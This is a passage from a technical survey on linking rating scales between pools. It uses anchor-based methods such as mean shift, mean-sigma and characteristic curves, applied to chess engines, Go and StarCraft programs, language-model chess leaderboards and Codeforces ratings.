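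The ratings from each judging session have their own zero point. To put a new session's ratings on an old session's scale, the organizer mixes in *anchor scripts*, essays that already have ratings from the old session. Suppose three anchor scripts had ratings of 1,400, 1,500 and 1,650 last year and 1,450, 1,560 and 1,690 this year. The new ratings are 50 points higher on average, so the organizer subtracts 50 from every rating in the new session. Alternatively, the organizer can hold the anchors at their old ratings and estimate ratings only for the new essays.

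An essay makes a steadier anchor than a player because its text never changes. If the anchors' ratings move relative to one another, the cause must be chance or a change in how people judge them. Stricter judging won't move the ratings, because a judge who dislikes both essays still has to choose one, but a change in criteria can. If this year's judges care more about spelling, a well-argued but badly spelled anchor will fall, and the link will depend on which anchors the organizer chose.

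To apply the method to AI, an evaluator could use human essays with known ratings as anchors, place them among essays written by models, and ask judges to compare them. Every choice between an anchor and a model's essay would be a bridge comparison. The anchors should be close in quality to the models' essays, because lopsided comparisons give an imprecise link.

### Mean shift and mean-sigma linking

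Once several anchors have ratings on both scales, the simplest link is a mean shift. Write x̄ for the anchors' average rating on the first scale and ȳ for their average on the second. The offset is the difference:

b = ȳ − x̄

A rating x on the first scale converts to x + b on the second. This assumes that a point means the same on both scales. Mean-sigma linking drops that assumption by also matching the standard deviations of the anchors' ratings, sₓ and s_y:

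a = s_y / sₓ

b = ȳ − a·x̄

The converted rating is then ax + b. With two anchors, this gives the line through both points. With more anchors, it averages out some of the error in each. But random error also spreads ratings out, so if one pool's ratings are much noisier than the other's, the ratio of standard deviations will be wrong even when the units are the same.

### Eight chess programs with two ratings

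The chess study shows how these formulas behave with real data. Ruoss and colleagues ran a private tournament among 11 programs in which each pair played 400 games. Eight of the programs also played on the chess website Lichess, almost entirely against other bots. Three of these eight were the researchers' own transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. The other five were versions of the engines Leela and Stockfish.

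| Program | Tournament | Lichess, against bots | Difference | Lichess games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M | 2,025 | 2,054 | −29 | 553 |
| Transformer, 136M | 2,259 | 2,156 | +103 | 169 |
| Transformer, 270M | 2,299 | 2,299 | 0 | 228 |
| Leela, policy network | 2,292 | 2,224 | +68 | 37 |
| Leela, value network | 2,418 | 2,318 | +100 | 46 |
| Leela, with search | 2,858 | 2,620 | +238 | 44 |
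| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2,711 | 2,713 | −2 | 30 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 2,940 | −5 | 42 |

The researchers anchored the tournament ratings by setting the 270M transformer's rating equal to its Lichess rating, so the difference of 0 between its two ratings is not evidence of agreement. They also warn against comparing the two sets of ratings directly.

AlphaZero with search has a tournament rating of 2,470 but never played on Lichess. Its predicted Lichess rating depends on which program is the anchor. The prediction is 2,470 using only the 270M transformer, 2,232 using only Leela with search, and 2,499 using only the 9M transformer. The mean shift uses all eight programs, whose Lichess ratings average 59 points below their tournament ratings, so it predicts 2,411.

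That average also depends on how the anchors are weighted. The median difference is 34 points. Weighting each program by its number of Lichess games gives an average of 16 points, mostly because the 9M transformer played almost half the games.

Mean-sigma linking also uses the anchors' standard deviations, which are 323 points in the tournament and 308 on Lichess. These give a slope of about 0.95 and an offset of 58. The prediction for AlphaZero is again 2,411, because its rating is close to the anchors' average. The two methods differ more for ratings far from that average. For a hypothetical program rated 3,200 in the tournament, the mean shift predicts 3,141 and mean-sigma predicts about 3,106. Removing Leela with search from the anchors changes the slope to 1.05 and raises the mean-sigma prediction to about 3,202. Eight anchors are therefore not enough to show which scale has the larger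 unit.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.96, but this mainly reflects the large differences in strength between the programs. The eight differences between the scales still have a standard deviation of 88 points, so a link through a single program could easily be wrong by that much.

Small numbers of games explain part of this spread. If the Lichess games had no draws and were evenly matched, a rating from 553 games would have a standard error of about 15 points and one from 30 games about 63. Combined with the smaller errors in the tournament ratings, these errors would produce a standard deviation of about 47 points and account for a little over a quarter of the variance in the differences. If the programs won 90% of their Lichess games, the standard deviation would be about 77 points and the share about three quarters. These estimates are rough because Lichess updates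 ratings after each game and the opponents' ratings also contain errors.

The programs also played under different conditions in the two settings. Stockfish ran on different chips. The tournament games began from standard openings, whereas on Lichess the transformers chose their first five moves with some randomness. The Lichess pool is not uniform either, since the 270M transformer earned a far higher rating against people than against bots.

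### Testing whether the link depends on the anchors

Population invariance requires different groups of anchors to give the same link. On average, tournament ratings are 25 points above Lichess ratings for the three transformers, 135 points above for the three Leela programs, and 4 points below for the two Stockfish versions.

When two tests cannot be equated, the link between them may differ across groups of test takers. Dorans and Holland (2000) discuss this problem in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* and introduce two measures of the variation based on root-mean-square differences. For a simple offset, such a measure is the square root of the average squared difference between each group's offset and the overall offset, weighted by group size. For the three chess families, it is about 60 points, enough to change the predicted score in an even match from 50% to 59%.

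Testing researchers often use a much stricter standard. Vařejková and colleagues, for example, use half a reported score point as the threshold for a difference that matters. The 60-point figure for the chess programs is uncertain, since each family has only two or three members and some played few games. But someone who had only Leela programs as anchors would have seen three positive differences and could not have known that Stockfish gave a different result.

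### Joint calibration and characteristic curves

An analyst can fit all the results from both pools together instead of calculating two sets of ratings and then linking them. In this *joint calibration*, each shared anchor has one strength that applies in both pools. The method gives more weight to anchors with more comparisons.

Fitting the pools together can, however, hide disagreements between them. In the chess example, Leela with search would receive a single rating, closer to its tournament result because it played 4,000 games there and only 44 on Lichess. The ratings would no longer show the 238-point disagreement. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide to software for the Rasch model, therefore recommends analyzing each test separately first and plotting the anchors' difficulties on one test against their difficulties on the other. If the points fall near a straight line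 parallel to the line of equality, the analyst can then fit the tests together.

Characteristic-curve methods choose the values of a and b that make the anchor questions' characteristic curves match as closely as possible across the two tests. A question's characteristic curve, calculated from that test's estimates, shows the expected score at every level of ability. For pairwise ratings, the equivalent curve would show an anchor's expected score against opponents of every strength.

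Characteristic-curve methods give less weight to rating differences that hardly affect results. Against an opponent rated 2,000, a program rated 2,800 should score 99.0% and one rated 3,000 should score 99.7%. Mean-sigma linking counts the full 200-point difference, whereas a characteristic-curve method counts only the small difference in expected score against opponents at that level.

A few bad anchors can still distort the result. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) address this problem for the Duolingo English Test in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. They calibrate each quarter's data separately. Before linking the quarters, they fit a provisional mean-sigma link, remove the anchor questions that deviate most from it and fit it again, up to five times. The final characteristic-curve link also limits the influence of any remaining outliers and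 gives more weight to questions with more answers.

They repeat the final link for 200 random draws from the range of plausible question parameters, so that uncertainty about the link carries through to the results. Over four quarters, their estimates of question difficulty had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a joint calibration of all the data, and the estimated uncertainties had a correlation of 0.97.

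That test has tens of thousands of questions in each quarter, so removing some anchors does little harm. The same procedure would be risky with only eight chess programs. It would first remove Leela with search, which seems reasonable. It would then remove the 9M transformer, whose Lichess rating is based on the most games. An anchor that disagrees with the others may be faulty, but it may also be the only one that reveals a real difference between the pools. It is safer to look for a specific cause, such as a hardware change, and to report the link with and without the anchor.

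### Recent uses with AI models

AI researchers have begun using these methods to build shorter and more consistent benchmarks. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate a model's ability from a few well-chosen questions. They needed to estimate the difficulty of every question in five benchmarks, but fitting a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so they divided each one into parts and calibrated the parts separately. For example, they divided the 5,600 questions they took from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, into 50 parts.

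Each part then had its own scale. Because the same thousands of models had answered every question, the researchers could use all of them as anchors and join the parts by mean-sigma linking. This is the one-group design at a size that would be impractical with people. Their system, ATLAS, then needed only 41 questions on average to place a model on the HellaSwag scale, where most models fall between −3 and 3, with a mean error of 0.157.

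Translated benchmarks pose a harder problem, because a model's ability may change with the language. If models do worse on a Swahili version than on the English one, the questions may have become harder or the models may know less Swahili. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tried to separate these explanations by testing for *differential item functioning*, where a question is unusually hard or easy for one group after allowing for the group's overall ability.

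One study used about 100 models and two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems in 11 languages and one of general knowledge in seven. Its anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rankings changed least across languages. The study used these anchors to align each language with English, then tested whether the difficulty of each remaining question had shifted.

On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the general knowledge questions shifted significantly. The mean shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 log-odds units (about 198 and 261 Elo points). In Swahili, 69% of the general knowledge questions shifted. A link based on a handful of translated questions could therefore depend heavily on which ones the evaluator chose.

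The study covers only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. It also depends on its anchors being stable, although the researchers selected them from the same data they used for the test. If translation made every anchor harder by the same amount, the anchors' rankings would stay the same, and the change would appear in the results as lower ability in that language.

Anchors can also keep a scale usable as models improve. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, gave questions to nine reference models, 40 times each, and used the pass rates to estimate the questions' difficulty. To add a new model, they keep those difficulties fixed and estimate only the model's ability. If the model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, their system searches for new ones that the model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then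 answer the new questions, which places those questions on the original scale.

This extension becomes less precise as new models improve beyond the reference models, because the reference models fail almost all of the new questions. A reference model facing a question that is 4 units of log-odds too hard would average only about 0.7 passes in 40 attempts. Adding stronger reference models as they appear would help, if they also answer enough old questions to connect the scales.

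### What changes when one group is human

None of these AI studies places a person on the same scale as the models. Researchers can give a model thousands of questions and run it again under the same conditions. People could answer the same questions, but they get tired, remember questions and usually have time for only a small part of a benchmark. The Duolingo test shows that calibration can work when each person answers only a few questions, but it uses data from hundreds of thousands of people per quarter.

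The human group also has to represent a specific population. Law students, newly qualified lawyers and senior partners may find different questions difficult. If these groups give different links, an evaluator who reports a human equivalent for an AI rating has to say which group it refers to. The same applies to people's working conditions, such as time limits, reference materials and incentives to make an effort.

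The most serious difficulty is telling ability apart from an advantage that applies only to the anchors. Suppose question j has difficulty bⱼ for people and bⱼ + δⱼ for AI models, where a negative δⱼ means that the question is easier for models. A model of ability θ then answers correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(bⱼ + δⱼ − θ))

If δⱼ has the same value δ for every question, the data determine only θ − δ. An item-bias test can find questions where the AI advantage is unusually large or small, but it cannot detect an advantage shared by all of them. If every anchor question had leaked into the models' training data and become easier by the same amount, the test would find no biased questions and the models would appear more able. To discover the problem, evaluators would need evidence from outside the anchor set, such as newly written questions or direct comparisons of work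 by people and models.

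## Programs that played in human rating pools

Games are the simplest setting for rating people and programs on one scale, because a program can enter a human pool and earn a rating there. Every rated game between a program and a person is a bridge comparison. Chess programs have played people for ratings since at least the 1980s, and programs for Go and the video game StarCraft II came later. The ratings these programs earned depend heavily on which opponents they met, even though they look like measurements on the human scale.

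### One chess network with two ratings

The clearest example is a 2024 result for Google DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer. Ruoss and colleagues connected it to Lichess to play blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Anyone could play it, but people on Lichess rarely play bots, so fewer than 4.5% of its games were against people. After 228 games its rating was 2,299. The researchers then ran it again, declining all games with bots, and after 174 games against people its rating was 2,895.

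If both ratings were on one scale, the 596-point gap would mean the network should score 97% against itself. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because even if the network won 90% of its games in both settings, the standard error of the difference would be only about 58 points.

The network's rating against people also can't be compared with ratings earned against bots. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, was rated 2,940 against bots, just 45 points above the network's rating against people. But in the study's private tournament, the same version of Stockfish finished 636 points ahead of the network.

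Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the discrepancy. One is that people resign lost positions, while bots play on and can escape. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it can switch between plans when several moves all look certain to win. Another explanation is that people and bots meet so rarely that their ratings are miscalibrated against each other. The last is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do. The researchers considered the discrepancy a side issue and did not test these explanations.

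### What would separate the explanations

Resignations are unlikely to account for the whole gap. A player 596 points stronger than its opponents would score 97% against them, but a stable rating of 2,299 means scoring about 50% against bots with that rating. Failing to finish won games could explain this difference only if, in every 100 games, the network lost 47 that it should have won, or drew 94 of them. The researchers had also reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five seemed more than 99% certain to win.

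Lichess's starting ratings could cause miscalibration between bots and people. According to a participant in the forum thread *Is Lichess Elo system OK?* (Eduard, 2023), people start at 1,500 and bots at 2,000. The two pools play too few games against each other to correct this 500-point offset, so bots will be underrated relative to people if the average bot is really more than 500 points stronger than the average human player.

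The developer of a chess engine called Zahak described something similar in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (Kaufman, 2021), another forum discussion. Bots running Stockfish keep beating weaker engines, which holds their ratings down. Zahak was rated about 2,400 on Lichess and 3,270 on a list of engines that play only each other. The two scales have different zero points, so the gap between these ratings does not measure the error, but the developer also said that a much weaker version had beaten every person it played.

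A fair test would give several different programs two Lichess accounts each, one that plays only people and one that plays only bots.

| Explanation | Expected result for other programs | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| People resign and bots play on | A gap only for programs that struggle to finish won games | End each game once Stockfish judges it won, then recompute both ratings |
| The pools are miscalibrated | A similar gap for every program | Arrange many rated games between established bots and established human players |
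| Bots punish tactical mistakes more | A gap only for programs that make such mistakes | Have Stockfish block the worst mistakes in both settings and see which rating rises more |

### Later ratings on Lichess

Later studies have added ratings from one pool or the other, but none has repeated the paired measurement. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites the two ratings as a reason to avoid the word "grandmaster" for chess networks that play with little or no search. It notes that the only evidence from these networks' games against people comes from blitz on Lichess and one five-game exhibition. Nobody has tested them at classical time limits, where games last for hours.

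*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports an exhibition in which a Leela network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. At the 95% level, five straight wins rule out only a lead of less than about 34 points. The result therefore supports a rating of at least about 2,134, whereas grandmaster play usually means a rating of 2,500.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report Lichess ratings for another Leela network that played only bots. In October 2026 it was rated 2,306 at bullet (the fastest of the three formats), 2,099 at blitz and 2,237 at rapid. Lichess rates each format separately (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020), so each is effectively its own pool. The network's ratings differed by up to 207 points across these pools.

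Researchers sometimes treat a rating earned against bots as a ranking among people. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network reached a blitz rating of 1,493 after 55 games and concludes that it was better than 51% of Lichess players. But only 13% of those games, about seven, were against people. If ratings in the bot and human pools differ by hundreds of points at this level too, the percentile could be far off.

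Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) report the largest set of games against people in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Versions of their program Allie, which learned from human games, and an older program played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version of Allie always imitated a 2,500-rated player. It played at a 2,260 level against opponents rated about 2,500, but at a 1,799 level against opponents rated about 1,100.

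Most of that difference comes from how the study calculated ratings. It followed FIDE's rules, which treat a perfect score as a lead of 800 points, so no program could have received a performance rating above about 1,900 against 1,100-rated players. A program with a true rating of 2,260 should score 99.9% against them, and a score of about 98% gives a rating of 1,799, so losing two points in every 100 games was enough to lower the estimate by more than 400 points.

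Another version of Allie adjusted its play to its opponent. It performed at 1,196 against 1,100-rated players and at 2,528 against 2,500-rated ones. This makes it a good practice opponent, but it cannot serve as an anchor between rating pools because it has no fixed strength.

### How computer-chess lists got human-looking numbers

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) initially used games against rated people to set the level of its whole rating list, although its machines mostly played one another. *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a discussion among computer-chess hobbyists, includes a record of adjustments to the list, all of them downward. The association lowered the ratings by 72 points in two steps in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988, 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000, for a total of roughly 280 points. The reason given for the change in 2000 was that the top computers'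 ratings were too high compared with people's.

*Dedicated Chess Machine Elo vs Human Elo, a least squares analysis*, by JayRod, compares chess machines' Swedish ratings with their ratings against people in Europe between 1987 and 1991. The 14 entries, each based on 15 to 28 games against people, have a correlation of 0.80. A least-squares line through them has a slope of 1.05, so 100 extra points on the Swedish list went with about 105 extra points against people. But the slope's standard error is 0.23 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.54, so the data are compatible with the two scales having equal units or very different ones.

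The machines' ratings against people were on average 92 points higher than their Swedish ratings. A participant in the thread suspected that the 100-point cut of 2000 caused the gap. If the table uses Swedish ratings from after that cut, an adjustment meant for the strongest computers made the old machines look too weak, and no single offset could have suited both.

Later lists dropped the games against people. Volunteers compile the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) by running engines against one another. Stockfish 17.1 has almost 3,800 points on their blitz list and about 3,600 on their rapid list. De Billoëz concluded that at least one of the numbers was wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that the lists are two unconnected pools and the testers have never shown interest in linking them. Neither list measures how far Stockfish is above Magnus Carlsen, whose FIDE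 rating is around 2,800.

An engine-only list still needs a reference point, and its makers often take one from an older list. Kominek, for example, gave one engine its CCRL rating in his own tournament. Sandmann and colleagues gave a Leela network the 2,292 rating it had in the DeepMind tournament. The DeepMind researchers had anchored that tournament to the transformer's Lichess rating against bots. If they had used its rating against people instead, the same game results would have given Sandmann's full network a rating of 2,864 rather than 2,268.

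Hobbyists have tried to convert engine ratings back to the human scale. A formula quoted in JayRod's thread estimates a FIDE rating as 0.7 times the CCRL rating plus 840. It gives Stockfish about 3,500 from the blitz list and 3,360 from the rapid list. No one in the thread explains what data the formula came from, and both results are too far above any human rating to be checked against one.

Participants in Kaufman's thread found a better anchor, a Lichess bot called MiniHuman that was rated 2,433 at blitz. It had played 141 different opponents, only one of them a bot. Anyone could run the same network in an engine tournament to link engine ratings to ratings earned against people. The bot's game data would still need cleaning, because 24 of the 141 opponents had broken the site's rules.

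### Go and StarCraft II

DeepMind tied its Go program AlphaGo to human ratings mainly through one person. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper fixed its rating scale by giving Fan Hui his existing rating of 2,908, and on that scale the version that played him was rated 3,140. The formal games alone show only that AlphaGo was probably at least 34 points stronger. All ten games together suggest a lead of about 241 points, with a standard error of 137, if we ignore the different time limits.

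Wise cites the rating of 5,185 attributed to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, as an example of putting AI on the same scale as people. Most of the gap between Fan Hui's rating and that one came from games between programs. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and beat that version 100–0. A hundred straight wins establish a lead of only about 607 points, so the rest of the gap depended on chains of games through other programs.

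AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, had a broader link to human ratings because it played on Battle.net, the game's public server, which matches players of similar strength. DeepMind's 2019 paper reports ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 on the server's own scale for the game's three races, and places the program above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar earned these ratings against many people, and the matchmaking kept the games reasonably close.

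### When the program wins nearly every game

Direct links become less precise as programs improve and their results become lopsided. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. If we treat those opponents as a single player, the record implies a lead of 1,077 points. One more loss would have reduced the estimate to 957.

Draws also limit the rating gap that can be measured in chess. One hobbyist in De Billoëz's thread reports that Crafty, a much older engine, always draws at least one of about ten long games against the latest engines. If a weaker player can always draw one game in ten, the stronger player can't score above 95%, and the measured gap can't exceed 512 points however much the stronger player improves.

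The starting position also affects the measured gap. Kominek compared ten top engines with twelve that were about 160 points weaker, using 324 starting arrangements of the pieces. The average gap ranged from 84 points in the arrangement where draws were most common to 244 in one where they were much rarer. The standard chess position was third worst at separating the two groups.

A handicap can make the games close again. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. In chess, the stronger player can give up a piece or accept less thinking time. If d is the program's lead and h is the value of the handicap, both in log-odds, then

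P(program wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(h − d))

The results of handicap games determine only d − h, the rating gap minus the handicap's value in rating points, so h must be estimated from other data. With 100 games and a lead of 800 points, a handicap that makes the match even reduces the standard error of the measured gap from 175 points to 35. The handicap therefore makes the estimate of d more precise as long as the standard error of h is below about 171 points.

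Converting a handicap into rating points also assumes that the handicap is worth the same to every player. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against the program Crazy Stone after giving it four handicap stones, which is a lead of 210 points despite the handicap. DeepMind's paper equates one amateur rank with about 230 points, and a stone is traditionally worth about one rank. Four stones would then be worth about 920 points, and AlphaGo's full lead would be about 1,130. If a stone were worth only 150 points in games between these programs, the lead would be 810.

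Thinking time raises the same problem. A common rule in computer chess is that doubling an engine's thinking time adds about 75 rating points. Kominek found that doubling the number of positions Stockfish 11 could examine, from an already high level, raised its score to 56.4% over 648 games. That is worth 45 points. Over ten doublings, the two figures would differ by 300 points.

Kominek also built long chains in which each version of Stockfish played only itself with larger and smaller search budgets. The ratings of two older versions rose above 4,000, while those of newer versions levelled off near 3,600. Stockfish 10 also received a higher rating than Stockfish 11, but Stockfish 11 scored 55.6% when the two played on equal terms at one of the largest budgets. He concluded that different versions should keep playing each other at every level.

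JayRod ran into a similar problem when estimating their own rating. They broke even with engines rated about 1,900 to 2,000 on the CCRL scale, which the formula converts to a FIDE rating of 2,170 to 2,240, but their results against human masters suggested about 1,950. The engines had 12 to 15 seconds per move, while JayRod had no limit. Another participant pointed out that taking eight times as long as the engine is three doublings, or 225 points. That would explain most of the difference, although the calculation applies a rule about engines to a person.

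### Who played, and how hard they tried

On a public server, both sides choose whether to play. Zahak's author said that people usually play bots in casual games that don't affect ratings, so the few who play rated games may be unusual. Some may be specialists. A US master in JayRod's thread reported doing much better against engines than friends with similar ratings, thanks to practice. (Specialists have also beaten very strong Go programs.)

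Bot operators can be selective about opponents too. In Eduard's thread, one operator accused another of raising a bot's rating by beating far weaker bots, which made up 67 of its 71 wins. Playing weaker bots should not raise a rating on average if the ratings are accurate, because the expected score rises with the rating gap, but it does if the weaker bots are overrated.

Lichess has few human players at the highest ratings. *Matilda* (2026) reports that bots and accounts flagged for cheating made up 59–77% of an unfiltered sample rated between 2,900 and 3,000, and 76–98% above 3,000. A program rated 2,895 against people has probably played mostly weaker opponents, so the accuracy of its rating depends on the Elo curve holding across large rating differences.

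A fourth possible explanation for the DeepMind network's two ratings is that people try less hard against bots. Chessiverse, a company that sells games against bots, says this is generally true. It also found that people with the same Lichess rating can perform very differently, because some are experimenting and others are trying to win. If people play 100 points below their usual strength against a bot, the bot's rating will settle about 100 points too high, and more games won't correct it. In the experiment with two accounts per program, this would look the same as miscalibration, because every program would benefit.

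Telling the two apart would require changing people's motives, for example by offering prize money or hiding which opponents are bots. Everyone who played Allie knew it was a program. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity on Battle.net, so its opponents had no particular reason to experiment or give up early, although they had all opted in to possibly meeting it.

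## Links through fixed opponents and shared problems

Language models rarely enter human rating pools, so evaluators often link them to human ratings indirectly. A model plays a chess engine that has a rating on a human scale, or it attempts problems that people have also attempted. If the engine's human rating is R and the model's results place it d points higher, the model's estimated human rating is R + d. The same formula applies to a shared problem, with R as the problem's difficulty for people. Both methods assume that the opponent or problem is as hard for the model as it is for people.

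### Game Arena's estimated human ratings

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 as a place where AI models play each other, starting with chess. The first rating list gave estimated human ratings of 1,686 to OpenAI's o3 and 1,395 to xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. Based on that gap, o3 would be expected to score 84% against Grok 4.

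Games between models can establish that gap, but not where the two models stand among people. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred games for every pair of models, and Chessdom put the number at 40 or more. According to a blog post, tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), the models were linked to human ratings through games against the engine Stockfish at skill levels 0 to 3, each of which had an assumed human rating. The post is a weak source, since it lists o3 at 2,500, which would mean a 99.8% score against Grok 4.

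DeepMind had already used a similar method. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports "internal" ratings from games among programs, then converts them to "external" ones with a straight line fitted to Stockfish's published ratings.

These conversions depend on the ratings assigned to Stockfish's levels. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) puts level 0 at about 1,300 and level 7 at about 2,500. If 1,300 is right, Claude Opus 4, at 667 in tontuftechies' list, should score about 2.5% against level 0, the weakest anchor. Its rating on the human scale would then depend almost entirely on games against other models.

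The choice of opponent levels can also change the measured gap between two systems. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* rates DeepMind's chess transformer at 2,682 and a network based on Llama, Meta's language model, at 2,630. DeepMind's network did much better against levels 5 to 7, but the two did about equally well against levels 9 and 10, so an evaluator who used only those higher levels would have found almost no gap.

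*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on Game Arena by February 2026, but it did not give human equivalents for those ratings.

### One leaderboard's chain from Lichess to FIDE

The public leaderboard chessbenchllm documents each step that links its language models' ratings to human ratings. In November 2026, its top language model was Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort, with a Lichess rating of 2,243 and an estimated FIDE rating of 2,132.

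The chain starts with four anchor programs whose ratings never change. Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, neural networks trained to play like people of particular strengths, are rated 1,628 and 1,816. The engine Eubos is rated 2,357. These ratings come from Lichess, so the leaderboard relies on Lichess rating these programs correctly relative to people. The two Lichess ratings of DeepMind's transformer differ by 596 points, which shows how large an error is possible. The last anchor, a program that moves at random, is rated 400 only because Lichess ratings go no lower.

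A model then plays the anchors and other models, and the software computes its rating with Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks uncertainty. The sampling error is large. After 13 games, Gemini 4 Carbon's rating had a 95% interval of 2,038 to 2,449. At high reasoning effort, the same model had a rating of 2,101 after losing its only game, so that rating must come almost entirely from the software's starting assumptions.

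This step also assumes that the Elo curve holds across wide rating gaps, because no anchor is rated between 400 and 1,628. A model rated halfway between them would score 97% against the random mover and 3% against Maia-1100, so its rating would depend mostly on games with other models.

The anchors may also be inconsistent with each other. Against opponents rated 2,000, Eubos should drop about 7 points in 64 games, but chessbenchllm shows that it dropped only half a point, winning 63 games and drawing one. Either nearly all its opponents were much weaker than 2,000, or games against Eubos imply lower ratings for the best models than games against the Maia networks do.

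The final step converts Lichess ratings to FIDE ratings with survey data from the website ChessGoals. This conversion assumes that a model would do as well in FIDE events as people with the same Lichess rating. It stretches the scale as well as shifting it. Near Gemini's rating, 100 Lichess points become about 126 FIDE points, so the standard error of 105 Lichess points becomes about 132 FIDE points. If people's FIDE ratings typically differ from the converted values by 100 points, the total error is about 166.

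The survey covers only Lichess ratings from 1,715 to 2,500, so most models on the leaderboard have no FIDE estimate. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026) points out that FIDE, like Lichess, keeps separate ratings for different formats, so a conversion also has to match time limits.

The leaderboard's author predicts that language models would do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. DeepMind's transformer, however, got its higher rating against people. We can't tell from either case whether a given language model's rating overstates or understates how well it would do against people.

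### Three human ratings for o3

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) used the engine Dragon 1 as a fixed opponent. They assumed that its lowest skill level corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250 and that each further level adds 125. Holding the engine's ratings fixed, they found the rating at which a model's expected total score equals its actual total, then added 35 points because the models always played Black. At low reasoning effort, o3 was rated 758, somewhat above the average Chess.com player's 611.

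| Source | Anchors | Human scale | Rating of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | Stockfish, levels 0–3 | Assumed human ratings | 1,686 |
| chessbenchllm | Maia, Eubos, random mover | Lichess classical | 1,334 |
| Kolasani and colleagues | Dragon 1, levels 1–5 and 10 | Chess.com | 758 (low effort) |

The scales and the tasks both differ. Game Arena showed models the moves played so far and gave them three more tries after an illegal move. Kolasani and colleagues did not show earlier moves, and a model had to request the board and the list of legal moves. When they removed the list, Grok 3 Mini's score against a random player fell by almost 30 percentage points.

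o3's rating of 758 also fits its own results badly. Without the correction for playing Black, the rating is 723, which predicts a score of 46% against level 5, but o3 scored 71.9%. Because the rating is fitted to match o3's total score, o3 must have done worse than predicted against the weaker levels.

Forfeits are a likely cause. A model lost if it timed out or repeatedly failed to give a valid move, however good its position was. If a model forfeits 20% of its games, it can't score above 80%, so its measured lead over any opponent can't exceed 241 points. Games against an engine rated 250 therefore can't give it a rating above 491. Weak anchors pull down the rating of a model that plays well but sometimes forfeits.

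Ratings at the bottom of these scales are uncertain. Kolasani and colleagues used games to measure the rating of a player that moves at random, and got −122. chessbenchllm assigns such a player 400, a number that doesn't come from games. Some of the difference arises because one scale is based on Chess.com and the other on Lichess.

### How a program gets a Codeforces rating

Codeforces runs online programming contests. It ranks contestants by the problems they solve, with penalties for slow solutions and failed attempts, and rates them on an Elo-like scale. Its rules restrict AI use during contests, so evaluators usually give a model the problems afterwards and work out where it would have placed.

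If person i has rating rᵢ, the expected number of people ahead of a model rated r is

A(r) = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

The model's expected place is 1 + A(r). Its performance rating is the r that makes the expected place equal the observed one. Raising r always lowers A(r), so a computer can find this rating by repeatedly halving the range of possible ratings.

Suppose four people rated 1,200, 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800 enter a contest, and the model would have come third. Two people are ahead of it, so A(r) must be 2. A rating of 1,400 is too low because it gives 2.41, and 1,600 is too high because it gives 1.59. A rating of 1,500 gives exactly 2, so that is the model's rating. If the model had come second, its rating would be 1,758. If it had come first, no finite rating would fit, because A(r) never reaches zero.

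*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly different equation that sets the sum equal to the place, without the extra 1. In this tiny contest, that would lower the rating for third place from 1,500 to 1,242. The difference is negligible in the middle of a field of thousands, but it could lower a second-place finisher's rating by 100 points or more.

### Three procedures for the same scale

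The main procedures use different problems and different human data.

| Procedure | Problems | Human data | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeElo | 54 contests from 2024, without Division 1 | Contestants' ratings and scores | Average over contests |
| OpenAI | Division 1 contests from December 2023 and 2024 | Contestants' ratings and places | Rating that makes the model's places most likely |
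| LiveCodeBench Pro | Individual Codeforces problems | Each problem's difficulty rating | Most probable rating, given a prior |

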